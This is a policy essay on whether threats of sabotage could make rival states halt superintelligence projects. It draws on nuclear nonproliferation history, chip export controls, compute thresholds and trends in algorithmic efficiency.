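An attack on a data centre could harm many people unconnected to the feared project. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in a plant with one main purpose, whereas a large data centre might also serve hospitals, banks and government offices. The extra harm gives the target more reason to halt the project, as in the earlier calculation. But it would also make the attack look more like one on the whole country, and the target more likely to retaliate. The coercer knows this, so the target has more reason to suspect a bluff. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a state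 can deter attacks by placing vulnerable assets near civilian populations, because escalation then seems more likely. A target could use the civilian role of its data centres in the same way.

Precise sabotage might avoid much of this harm. Corrupting a single training run, for example, would not affect a hospital's records. Such sabotage would also be easier to deny, and Mueller points out that a state expecting to remain anonymous is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But a state cannot use anonymous sabotage to make a demand, as Stuxnet showed, so the form of attack least harmful to civilians is also poorly suited to bargaining.

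Carrying out a threat may also harm the coercer. When Israel bombed Osirak, neither its own economy nor those of its allies depended on the reactor. But American and Chinese companies rely on overlapping supply chains for chips and electronics, so an attack on a chip factory could cause shortages in both countries. A target may doubt that its rival would accept such losses. Threats that would harm the coercer may still work, though, since Morgan and Kobayashi found no evidence that sanctions threats work better when they would cost little to carry out.

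Integration probably does the most damage to assurance. Libya could hand over its centrifuges and Syria could clear the site of its reactor, leaving each with visibly less of the feared technology. A country that stopped a superintelligence project would still need its data centres, chips and engineers for ordinary AI. Its rival would have reason to worry that the project could quickly resume, and therefore to keep spying and retain any hidden access to the target's computers. The target would still be under threat after complying, because it could not easily tell those precautions from preparations for another attack.

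Mueller suggests that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. Continued access to foreign chips or markets might meet that condition, and the other side could see that access had been restored more easily than it could verify a promise to end covert sabotage. States could also reassure each other by leaving their AI facilities open to attack, as proposed under MAIM. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate parts.

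Only the most extreme kind of coercion has clearly overcome the obstacles to inspecting an integrated economy. After the First World War, the victorious Allies sent inspectors into thousands of German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. Germany had to accept the loss of secrets because it had been defeated. Even so, inspectors found it hard to tell what some machines were for, and the firm Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway equipment. The Allies' experience is some evidence that pressure can force a country to open its dual-use industry to inspection, but neither the United States nor China could put the other in Germany's position without winning a war.

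### What would settle the question

Researchers could test much of this before governments negotiate. A group of companies and independent experts could run ordinary work on a real cluster and hide forbidden training runs among it. One team would use the proposed monitoring system to look for the forbidden runs, while a second would use the same data to learn as much as possible about the cluster's other work. If the monitors caught most violations and the second team learned little, even with better AI and years of stored records for both teams, large AI projects would look more like nuclear plants than like biotechnology. If each improvement in detection came with a roughly equal loss of secrecy, they would better fit the dead zone.

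The trials would need to include an intelligence recursion, or the closest available substitute, because MAIM depends on recognising one. If a monitoring system could measure the size of a training run but not detect automated AI research, it could support a limit on compute but not the narrower threat that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer.

Measuring the effect of threats requires different evidence. For each of the 29 cases, historians could record whether and when either side threatened or sabotaged the other's programme, and whether the target then became more or less willing to accept inspectors. The most informative cases would be those where the technology stayed the same while the threat changed. Iran is one of them. It accepted closer inspections in 2015 and has since been bombed, but its enrichment technology is as hard to distinguish from a weapons programme as it was then.

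## Who is threatened: client states, peer rivals and private firms

Even if inspectors could verify a limit on AI, the target of a threat would still need a reason to accept it. Most of the targets in the nuclear record were much weaker than the states threatening them, and a few depended on those states for protection. The targets' governments also ran the weapons programmes, so a leader who gave in could cancel the work. A contest between the United States and China over AI would differ in both respects, because both countries have nuclear weapons, and private companies do much of the AI development.

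### Dependence between equals

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller finds that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from pursuing nuclear weapons, and only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued them. China fits neither description. No American troops defend it, so the United States cannot threaten to withdraw protection, as it did with South Korea, but about 15 percent of China's exports went to the United States in 2024. By Miller's reasoning, economic pressure should have some effect on China, but much less than on a client state. The pressure would also come late, because Chinese companies are already building advanced AI.

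Miller's study is even less informative about a Chinese threat against the United States. It measures dependence on the United States, so it cannot include cases where the United States is the target. Americans rely on China for minerals and manufactured goods, so China could do economic damage, but the United States could retaliate in ways that South Korea could not in 1975.

Two Cold War episodes come closer to a confrontation between great powers. China was the target in both and was the much weaker side.

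### American plans against China's programme, 1963–64

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and asked his officials for ways to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, listed ways to make China sign a ban on nuclear tests, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, then acting chairman, considered open force unrealistic, partly because China might sign under pressure and then break its word.

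Kennedy hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in restraining China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev declined and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

American officials then explored other options. Taiwan's government proposed commando raids, but Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without China shooting them down. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan required many flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

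Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against a strike. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he set out the problems with an attack:

- American intelligence might not have found all the targets.
- Destroying the known sites would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
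- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation abroad.

He also saw advantages in a successful strike, which would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from moving toward one.

Johnson's doubts about intelligence proved correct. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had identified at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium. Johnson himself believed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, when it had been producing suitable material since January 1964.

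On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a bomb would be better than attacking it without provocation, and Johnson agreed. They left open the option of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting. They also approached the Soviet Union again, but its ambassador showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

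Burr and Richelson believe the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter. But the president was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. We cannot tell whether any of these reasons would have been enough on its own.

The United States never presented China with a clear demand backed by a threat. Kennedy said publicly that he wanted to take steps against China's nuclear programme, but most of the planning was secret. When an official suggested using a speech to hint at an attack, Robert Johnson objected that the warning would help China prepare.

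After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not become aggressive as Kennedy had feared. An American presidential committee responded to the test by recommending a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. States began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and China joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power. The treaty did set a limit, but that limit restrained other countries and did not result from a successful threat against China.

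This is a problem for MAIM, which assumes that states would sabotage a rival's project rather than live with the result. In 1964 the United States decided against attacking China's nuclear sites, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Anyone attacking American or Chinese data centres would have more to fear, because both countries now have nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM could reply that superintelligence would alarm leaders more than a few bombs, and that attackers now have more covert methods. According to one of his officials, Kennedy wished for an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese sites, and a cyberattack is closer to that than anything he had.

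### Soviet threats against China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union did threaten China. The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). After a second battle there, the Soviet Union alternated between offering border talks and hinting at nuclear attack. China did not take the threats seriously at first, and its premier, Zhou Enlai, called the Soviet moves "an empty show of strength".

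Chinese leaders changed their minds in August. On 13 August Soviet forces killed 38 Chinese soldiers in another border clash. Soviet officials were also asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. One official asked an American diplomat in Washington. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about these enquiries. China immediately ordered preparations for war, and in September it agreed to meet the Soviets.

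Gerson calls the Soviet nuclear threats against China in 1969 a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. The success was narrow because the Soviet Union had demanded only border negotiations. China kept its nuclear programme and carried out two tests in late September. Talks opened on 20 October, but a final agreement took decades.

Chinese leaders still feared a Soviet attack after agreeing to talk. Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. When other Chinese leaders studied the minutes, they saw that Kosygin had never firmly ruled out a nuclear strike and began to suspect that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack. Mao Zedong and most of the leadership left the capital in October. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so. The Soviet threats had pushed China into negotiating,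 but they had also frightened its leaders enough to make them distrust the talks. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma in a more dangerous form than in Libya or Iraq, because the frightened state had nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever intended to strike China. Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack, though they may have given more thought to a conventional one. They could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and they feared a long war against China's huge army. China relied mainly on that army to deter them. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, and Mao did not consider his country a real nuclear power.

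The Soviet threats also helped push China towards the United States. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) presents American documents from that summer in which Chinese officials hinted at better relations with the United States, often while expressing alarm about a Soviet attack. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Pressure on China's AI projects might similarly push China closer to Russia, and Chinese pressure on American projects might strengthen American alliances.

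The 1969 crisis thus provides modest support for the claim that threats can make a nuclear power negotiate, but it is not evidence that they can make one give up a technology.

### Would either side back down today?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, one of the critics of MAIM discussed earlier, tries to estimate how such a confrontation would go if China tried to stop an American project to build superintelligence. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect the project to leave it almost powerless. If China expected this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

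The percentages are Delaney's judgements rather than frequencies from past cases, and the total estimates the chance of a slowdown, not of a lasting agreement. His reasons are more useful than the total. He thinks the United States might dismiss a Chinese threat because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. China similarly dismissed the Soviet threats of March 1969. He also expects that attacks on American AI would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, which resembles the exception American officials made in 1964.

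### How a threat reaches a company

Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il could stop their countries' nuclear programmes by giving an order. If China demanded that the United States halt a project at an American company, more people would have to act:

1. The American government believes the threat and decides that it wants the project to stop.
2. It has the legal power to stop the work and is willing to use it.
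3. The company obeys, instead of fighting the order in court or lobbying Congress to overturn it.
4. Officials confirm that the work has stopped and has not continued in secret or moved abroad.
5. They convince China of this.

The nuclear cases are informative about the first and last steps. The middle steps rarely caused trouble in those cases because the government was also the developer. If a middle step failed, a government could not comply even if it wanted to, and its rival might easily mistake this for defiance.

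In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that the American government has only limited influence over its AI companies. He expects them to resist costly protection against attack if they see no need for it. They would presumably resist a halt to their main research even more strongly. Companies also affect how threatened a rival feels. They have good reason to make dramatic predictions about AGI, because these attract investors, and Mueller notes that the government has much less influence over expectations. A foreign leader could therefore be responding partly to claims made to raise money.

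Delaney acknowledges that treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification. He defends it by arguing that the government would probably become more involved if China started sabotaging American projects. This is reasonable, but the government might take more control only after the sabotage had begun, when deterrence had already failed.

### Chemical companies under inspection

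The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rival governments can open private industry to international inspectors. Each member state must use its own laws to apply the ban to people and companies in its territory. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities report this to their government, which passes the information to the inspecting organisation. During inspections, companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or withholding unrelated records.

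Governments have kept some control over inspections. Under the convention, one member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country at short notice. But American law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

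American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and had advised its negotiators for years. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with nonmembers. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, report that exclusion from these markets could have cost American companies $600 million a year.

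But the companies had to give up little, because they could keep making the plastics, fertilisers, medicines and other products that earned their money. Stopping an intelligence recursion would require AI companies to abandon research on which some of them have staked their future. The chemical companies also faced no threat from a rival to attack their plants. The convention is encouraging evidence that governments can check private companies' compliance, but much weaker evidence that companies would accept a halt.

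### Threatening the company directly

A coercer can sometimes bypass the target's government and put pressure on private firms instead. Under secondary sanctions, a state penalises foreign companies for doing business with a country it has sanctioned. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the European Union tried to preserve the deal by forbidding European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. The French energy company Total still withdrew from a large gas project in Iran. American banks took part in most of Total's financing, so the company had more to fear from the United States than from the European Union.

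The United States has also coerced a major Chinese company. In April 2018 it banned American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a telecommunications manufacturer that had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then misled American officials about disciplining its staff. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To have the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion penalty, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the American government.

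Miller's condition seems to apply to companies too. China was not an American client state, but ZTE depended on American parts almost as heavily as a client depends on its protector. Huawei, a larger Chinese company with more technology of its own, survived similar restrictions.

The ZTE case still falls well short of what MAIM would require. The United States wanted ZTE to obey export rules, and obeying them did not threaten China's security or ZTE's main business. If a foreign power tried to stop a company's most advanced AI research, the company's government might cover its losses, find it new suppliers or forbid it to comply. China would also find it harder to use this method against American AI companies, because they do not depend on Chinese banks.

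### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a club of the leading AI states and private developers with common rules for military AI. They doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. They also consider an agreement between the American and Chinese governments too narrow, because other governments and private developers matter.

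The cartel might require military AI systems to carry digital watermarks, use special hardware or run on separate networks. Members would audit these systems and share advanced military AI only with countries that adopted the same standards. Outsiders would face stricter rules, as they do under the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join out of self-interest. Customers pay more for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, for example, and chemical companies feared losing markets. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to stop the trade in diamonds that finance wars, customs agencies do checks that diamond companies could not do themselves. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could make compliance a condition of their contracts.

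These precedents may make the cartel look easier than it would be, because none required companies to give up their most promising product. Not all of them have worked well. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped create the Kimberley Process, left it in 2011 because of its loopholes. A cartel could also protect its members from competition, a danger that Vaynman and Volpe recognise in governance arrangements that raise barriers to entry. Developers outside the cartel could weaken it by publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

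The most serious objection comes from Vaynman and Volpe's own conditions for a cartel. They say it is possible only if being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and if nobody could gain a large advantage by cheating in secret. Without those conditions, the temptation to cheat would be too great for anyone to join. Hendrycks and colleagues assume the opposite about superintelligence. If they are right, the cartel would probably fail when it was needed most. Otherwise, it might produce useful limits on military AI without any threat of sabotage.

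### How far governments direct AI developers

American oversight has been largely voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have independent experts test their models before release and would protect the weights of unreleased models. Outside testing could help the government find out what a company is doing, but these promises do not give the government the power to cancel a project.

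The European Union has stronger legal powers over companies that are mostly based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But the law generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

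China's government can restrain its companies more easily. In November 2020 its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Delaney considers it fairly accurate to treat China as a single decision-maker. But the 2023 rules do not cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, and officials with power over a company may not understand its research.

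The European and Chinese rules are therefore weakest where MAIM most depends on state control, because an intelligence recursion would take place inside a laboratory, possibly long before the company had a product to sell. Governments have become better able to inspect developers and keep their products off the market. But Western governments do not set the developers' research goals or provide most of their funding, so the leading Western developers still resemble a regulated industry more than the Manhattan Project.

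That could change if governments took over the most advanced projects. They could then order a halt more easily, and the nuclear evidence would apply better in that respect. But a takeover would not make either China or the United States dependent on the other, so the 1969 case would remain a better guide than the South Korean or Taiwanese cases. A takeover could also make the threat more frightening, since a rival would have more reason to regard a government project as a weapon.

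### Testing a government's control

A government could find out how well it controls its developers by holding drills. Officials would order a company, without warning, to stop a training run. Outside experts would check how long this took, whether any of the work continued elsewhere and whether they could prove that it had stopped. If companies could reliably stop within hours and prove it to a sceptical foreigner, private ownership would be a much smaller obstacle to applying the nuclear evidence. But a company that had agreed to drills might still resist a real order that could cost it billions.

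The European Commission could provide a more realistic test by using its new powers to restrict an American company's models. The company might change how it conducts research in the United States, which would show that a foreign government can influence what happens inside a laboratory. Or it might just stop selling those models in Europe, which would suggest that this influence extends only to sales.

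A nuclear-armed rival's response is harder to test safely. Soviet archives could show whether the 1969 questions about attacking China were a bluff or preparation for a real strike. If they were a bluff, the crisis would be evidence that a state can frighten a nuclear-armed rival into talks without intending to attack. It would be much weaker evidence that a state would carry out such a threat if the rival refused.

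## Spread of computing power and speed of progress

A rival that fears a project needs something visible to threaten or inspect, whoever runs the project. In the nuclear cases this was usually the plant that produced bomb material, because a bomb requires at least a few kilograms of it. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Like bomb material, compute has very few suppliers. But the amount that a given AI project needs falls quickly, and AI may advance faster than governments can apply pressure and negotiate.

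### Uranium and chips

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures have barely changed since the 1970s because they depend mainly on physics. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers need much less and that the agency should cut the figures to about an eighth. Even if they were right, the agency would have to correct the figures only once.

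Making bomb material takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and few countries have either. Instruments can identify the material by its radiation. Inspectors can weigh it and compare the total with a plant's records.

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium because chips, like uranium, can be detected and counted, and because suppliers can refuse to sell them. Hatz places their work among proposals that treat advanced chips as a chokepoint, much like fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion).

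The comparison between AI chips and uranium works best for production. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Because production depends on so few companies, chips are easier to control at this stage than uranium, which more than a dozen countries have learned to enrich.

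The resemblance weakens after the chips leave the factory. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). The rest belongs to cloud companies, smaller developers and ordinary businesses. A project that lost its own data centre might be able to rent another, which Iraq could not do after losing its Osirak reactor.

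A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors can find that stolen plutonium is missing, but a stolen model leaves the original in place. Daley points out that a monitoring system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Controlling chips would still have some effect after the model is copied, because a state needs a great many of them to run a powerful model on a large scale.

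### A threshold that does not stay put

Several governments have used training compute, the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. A state could similarly warn that it would disable any unapproved training run above 10^26 operations. This would give MAIM the clear red line that its critics say it lacks.

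The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens:

1. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability.
2. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training method but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute buys. If *C* is capability and *F* is the number of operations, then *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, and the average value of *k* was 0.168.
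3. The remaining term, *b*, represents the quality of the algorithms. Among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year.
4. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families gave different values of *k*. The table shows how much the estimate changes with *k*.

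| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in one year | Operations needed in two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (from Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times (from Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, and their full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, an assumption they could not test.

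Estimates are higher for developers who are catching up. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a sixtyfold gain a year, but a critic replied that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, produced most of that result. The first developer to reach a capability may use far more compute than it needs, which makes the next one look very efficient. A state trying to stop the leader would care more about progress at the frontier, while a treaty restraining everyone would also have to deal with followers.

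A project becomes easier to hide as the number of operations needed to train a given model falls. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 80,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in five weeks. If the number of operations needed falls sixfold each year, about 13,000 H100s could produce the same result in the same time after one year, and about 2,200 could after two. A spy satellite is much more likely to find a cluster of 80,000 chips than one of 2,200.

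If the state that made the threat leaves the threshold at 10^26 operations, it will soon be ignoring projects as capable as those it once threatened to destroy. If it lowers the threshold, it makes a new demand on a rival that has already complied with the old one. The rival may conclude that concessions only lead to further demands, much as Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions would continue whatever he did. A lower threshold also covers many more projects. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and a threat to sabotage that many would be hard to believe.

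The coercing state could reduce the first of these problems by publishing a schedule in advance that lowers the threshold every year, but it would have to guess the rate. After two years, thresholds based on fourfold and twentyfold annual gains would differ by a factor of 25.

Rising efficiency also shortens the delay an attack causes. If efficiency rose sixfold a year and saboteurs destroyed half of a project's chips, the remaining half could produce the planned result only about five months late. To cause the delay of four or five years that an American planner expected from bombing China's nuclear sites in 1964, saboteurs would have to destroy more than 99.9 percent of the project's compute and prevent its replacement. The real delay would probably be longer in each case, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. In a close race, even five months could matter a great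 deal.

### How little compute some leading models used

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less.

So a threat tied to 10^26 operations in early 2026 would have missed several of the year's most capable models. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, drew a similar conclusion about regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. By the central estimate above, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress.

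On LessWrong, a pseudonymous writer called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more. This matters for MAIM, which concerns the single most advanced project. Better algorithms also help the developer with the most chips, so the first superintelligence might still come from an enormous data centre. The threshold would then work against the leader for a time but fail against developers a year or two behind.

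A count of training operations can also leave out much of what makes a model capable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, once took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now depend much more on later stages of training and on distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by spending more compute on each problem, without another training run.

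A limit could instead be based on what models can do. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pre-training "loss" until they could monitor their models better. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls as models improve, whether through more chips or better algorithms, so a limit on loss would not become outdated as quickly as one on compute. But satellites cannot observe a model's loss, and pre-training loss does not reflect what a model learns in later stages of training. Pachocki's proposal also relies on laboratories to report honestly and restrain themselves, and a rival considering sabotage would be unlikely to trust them to do so.

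### American chip controls as a test

The closest test of pressure in AI began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

American policy has since changed direction several times. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the United States restricted those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked a still weaker chip, the H20, then allowed sales again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 the administration announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200.

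In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using American chips, and sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The change followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week before the change, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

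China has retaliated, found ways around the controls and tried to replace American chips with its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2025 it did the same for several rare earths. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China's rare-earth controls were closer to coercion than the American chip controls were, because China threatened serious harm and the United States changed its policy. But that change loosened a restriction on technology and put no limit on AI.

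Smugglers have supplied some of the missing chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in the previous year. China probably gets more computing power by renting it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate from October, before the new American rule, that China had remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million H100s. This was expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

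Huawei leads the effort to replace Nvidia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study the company's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its electrical capacity from the rooftop cooling equipment, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to tell which buildings were running. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

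Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think the controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. The controls have therefore probably had much of their intended effect on Chinese hardware.

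They have had a smaller effect on Chinese models. Technology commentator Michael Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months until recently, and possibly nine now that the United States and its AI companies are trying to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at once (Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*). If China had only a fourteenth of America's compute and the same algorithms, sixfold yearly gains would imply a lag of about 18 months. The comparison is crude, because it treats one data centre in each country as representative of the whole, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of their shortage of domestic hardware, whether through rented chips, distillation or better algorithms of their own.

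Anthropic's figures suggest that even a country with few chips can train a model on the scale of many that Anthropic released in 2026, since Horinger alone could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A shortage of chips may limit how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many people can use the resulting model more than it limits the scale of the model they can train.

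The chip controls are only a partial test of coercion, because the United States uses them mainly to deny China an input to AI development. It has never offered to lift them if China halted a particular project or accepted inspections, so China has no way to comply. In this respect, the controls are more like Stuxnet than the threat to South Korea. They provide evidence about whether pressure slows a rival's AI industry, but not about whether the rival would accept a limit to end the pressure.

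The two governments have still kept talking. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In November, days after the new chip rule, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Their meeting that month produced no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

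The controls have not prevented talks, but there is little sign that they caused them. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which would mean that concern for good relations limited the pressure.

Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict chip supplies to states that stayed out. A country could regain access by accepting limits. This would be a much better test of coercion, although China might reject it for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

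### Comparing the clocks

Even if conditional pressure worked, it might work too slowly. The table compares some of the relevant periods.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First UN sanctions on Iran to the interim nuclear agreement | 7 years |
| Start of superpower arms talks to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2.5 years |
| Expert work on verifying a complete nuclear test ban (Daley) | About 20 years |
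| American chip controls so far, without an agreed limit | 4 years |
| Tenfold fall in the compute needed for a result (Ho and colleagues) | About 15 months |
| Estimated lag of Chinese models (Parekh) | 3 to 9 months |
| Doubling of the largest data centre's computing power (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and describes the record since August 2024. A sanctions campaign that began today and moved as fast as the one against Iran would produce an interim agreement in late 2033. If the record kept doubling at that rate, the largest data centre would by then be about 4,000 times as powerful as today's. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a few more doublings would change what inspectors had to monitor.

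Some forecasts leave much less time. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers cites predictions that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. Ho and colleagues extended past trends to October 2028 and estimated that AI might then complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of roughly 3 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because a shortage of compute could slow progress and automated research could speed it up.

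There is already some evidence that AI development is accelerating. An independent analysis by the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier (Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was also unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

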